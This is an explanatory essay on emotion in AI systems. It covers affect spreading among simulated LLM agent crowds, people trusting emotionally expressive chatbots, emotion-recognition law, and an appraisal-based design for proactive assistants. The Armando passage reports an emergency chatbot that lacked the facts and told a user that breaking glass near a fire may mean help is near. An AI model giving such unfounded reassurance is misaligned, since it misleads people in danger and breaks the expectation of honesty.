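When agents can observe one another, each agent's emotion becomes an input to the others. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (July 2026), the computer scientist Funda Durupinar simulated crowds of 10 to 26 agents in five settings, including a concert and a building evacuation. About every 3.5 seconds, a language model appraised what an agent could see and hear, given that agent's personality, recent memories and current emotion. No rule copied emotions from one agent to another.

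In one setting, agents stood along an 80-metre lane with four panicked agents at one end. Over 30 runs, alarm moved down the line at about one metre per second. Of the agents within 12 metres of the panicked group, 97% became alarmed at some point, compared with 15% of those furthest away. Durupinar then hid some or all of the signals that agents could observe:

| What agents could observe | Average share of the time spent alarmed |
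|---|---|
| All signals | 60% |
| Voices only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
| Movement only | 17% |
| Faces only | 16% |
| Nothing | 9% |

Voices had the largest effect because they reached the most agents. Gestures had more effect than faces, apparently because agents took a shielding gesture as evidence of a threat but a frightened face as a sign of someone else's feelings.

Alarm could also outlast the danger. In one version of the evacuation, the share of alarmed agents peaked at 47% and levelled off at 22% after the crowd reached safety, although the level varied widely between runs. Replacing four ordinary agents with calm ones, who called out reassurance, only reduced the share of time the others spent alarmed from 77% to 69%.

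Personality affected which emotion spread. When Durupinar added four angry agents to a crowd at a narrow gate, signs of anger among the other agents rose from 31% to 54% in a crowd with disagreeable personalities, but only from 8% to 14% in an ordinary crowd, which mostly responded with fear.

The figures for alarm include mild unease. In a crowd with stable personalities, agents were counted as alarmed 30% of the time but showed outward signs of it only 4% of the time. The building may also explain some of the fear in the evacuation, where alarmed neighbours no longer predicted an agent's next change in emotion once Durupinar accounted for differences between runs and changes over time. The experiment that hid the signals is stronger evidence of contagion because it used the same crowds under every condition.

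The results also depend on the language model. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Durupinar repeated the experiment in the lane with GPT-4o mini, alarm did not spread in any of 20 runs. The four agents who were supposed to start the panic showed almost no outward alarm, so the experiment can't show whether the other agents would have caught it. Durupinar also did not compare the simulated crowds with real ones.

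As a precaution, agents that work together should report the facts about a threat without displaying emotion. Another agent can check a report such as "The server stopped responding at 14:05", while a panicked message may only make it more afraid. Hiding every signal would keep fear from spreading, but it would also hide real warnings.

### People who trust the display

An emotional display can increase people's trust without making a system more reliable. According to Ortigoso and colleagues' review of earlier work, Brun and colleagues found that people rated an emotionally sensitive technical-support chatbot as more competent and trustworthy and were more willing to keep using it. The chatbot had no measurable effect on their emotions. Overestimating a system's competence is dangerous because users then see less reason to check its answers.

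Armando, the emergency version of Project Riley, shows how a system designed to keep people calm could give them unfounded reassurance. When a user asked where a fire was, the version without access to official documents didn't have the answer. It told the user not to panic at the sound of breaking glass, since this "may indicate that help is near", but the sound might equally mean that the fire was spreading. A plain "I don't know" would have been less comforting but safer.

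Attachment is a different risk, and someone who is attached to a system may keep using it after they stop finding it useful, or may feel guilty about how they treat it. Some people felt guilty after scolding Kismet. Project Riley's questionnaire had no questions about trust or attachment. To study attachment, researchers could give people the same chatbot with and without emotional displays for several weeks, then compare how often they follow wrong advice, how much time they spend with other people, and how they react when the service ends.

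The law distinguishes between simulating emotions and reading them. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable humanlike custom AI agents, according to the South China Morning Post (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026).

The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot that inferred from a pupil's voice that the pupil was upset could break this rule, but showing a sad face itself would not. Other parts of the Act can still apply to a system that simulates emotions, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

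### Appraisal as a rule for when to act

A designer can also use appraisal without simulating emotions. João Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes this for personal assistants that run all day and sometimes act without a request. He calls the decision about whether, when and how to act the "activation problem". He calls the appraisal "affective" only in the sense that it marks situations as urgent, risky or sensitive, and he does not claim that the assistant feels anything.

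In his example, an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the work warning immediately, mention the health alert at the next pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages were instead about a child on the way to hospital, they should come first.

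The proposed assistant appraises each situation for urgency, the harm of doing nothing, the risk of acting, how disruptive an interruption would be, its own uncertainty and several other factors. From these it calculates how ready each of its commitments is for action and compares each score with a threshold that depends on the context. If the threshold is 0.6 and the work warning scores 0.8, the health alert 0.5 and the school messages 0.2, only the warning passes. If news of the injury then raises the messages' score to 0.9, the messages and the warning both pass, and the assistant deals with whichever has the higher priority. It can then act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing.

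Ferreira keeps permission separate from appraisal. One checkpoint controls what the assistant may observe, and another controls what it may do. Neither changes through learning, so no amount of urgency can outvote them, as it could a fear unit with only one vote. The assistant can still stall if the permissions are too narrow.

The design also records appraisals that didn't lead to action, which a log of actions alone would omit. If the assistant didn't act on the health alert, an investigator could check whether it had missed the alert or judged that the alert could wait. Ferreira cautions that even a detailed log doesn't give direct access to the internal state that produced a decision.

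Nobody has tested the proposal. Ferreira says the paper "reports no empirical results", and he specifies what each calculation should take into account but leaves the formulas to whoever builds the system. A first test could compare an appraising assistant with one that follows a short list of fixed rules, such as always interrupting for messages that mention a hospital. Researchers would give both the same days of messages and alerts, then count each assistant's missed emergencies, needless interruptions and actions taken without permission.
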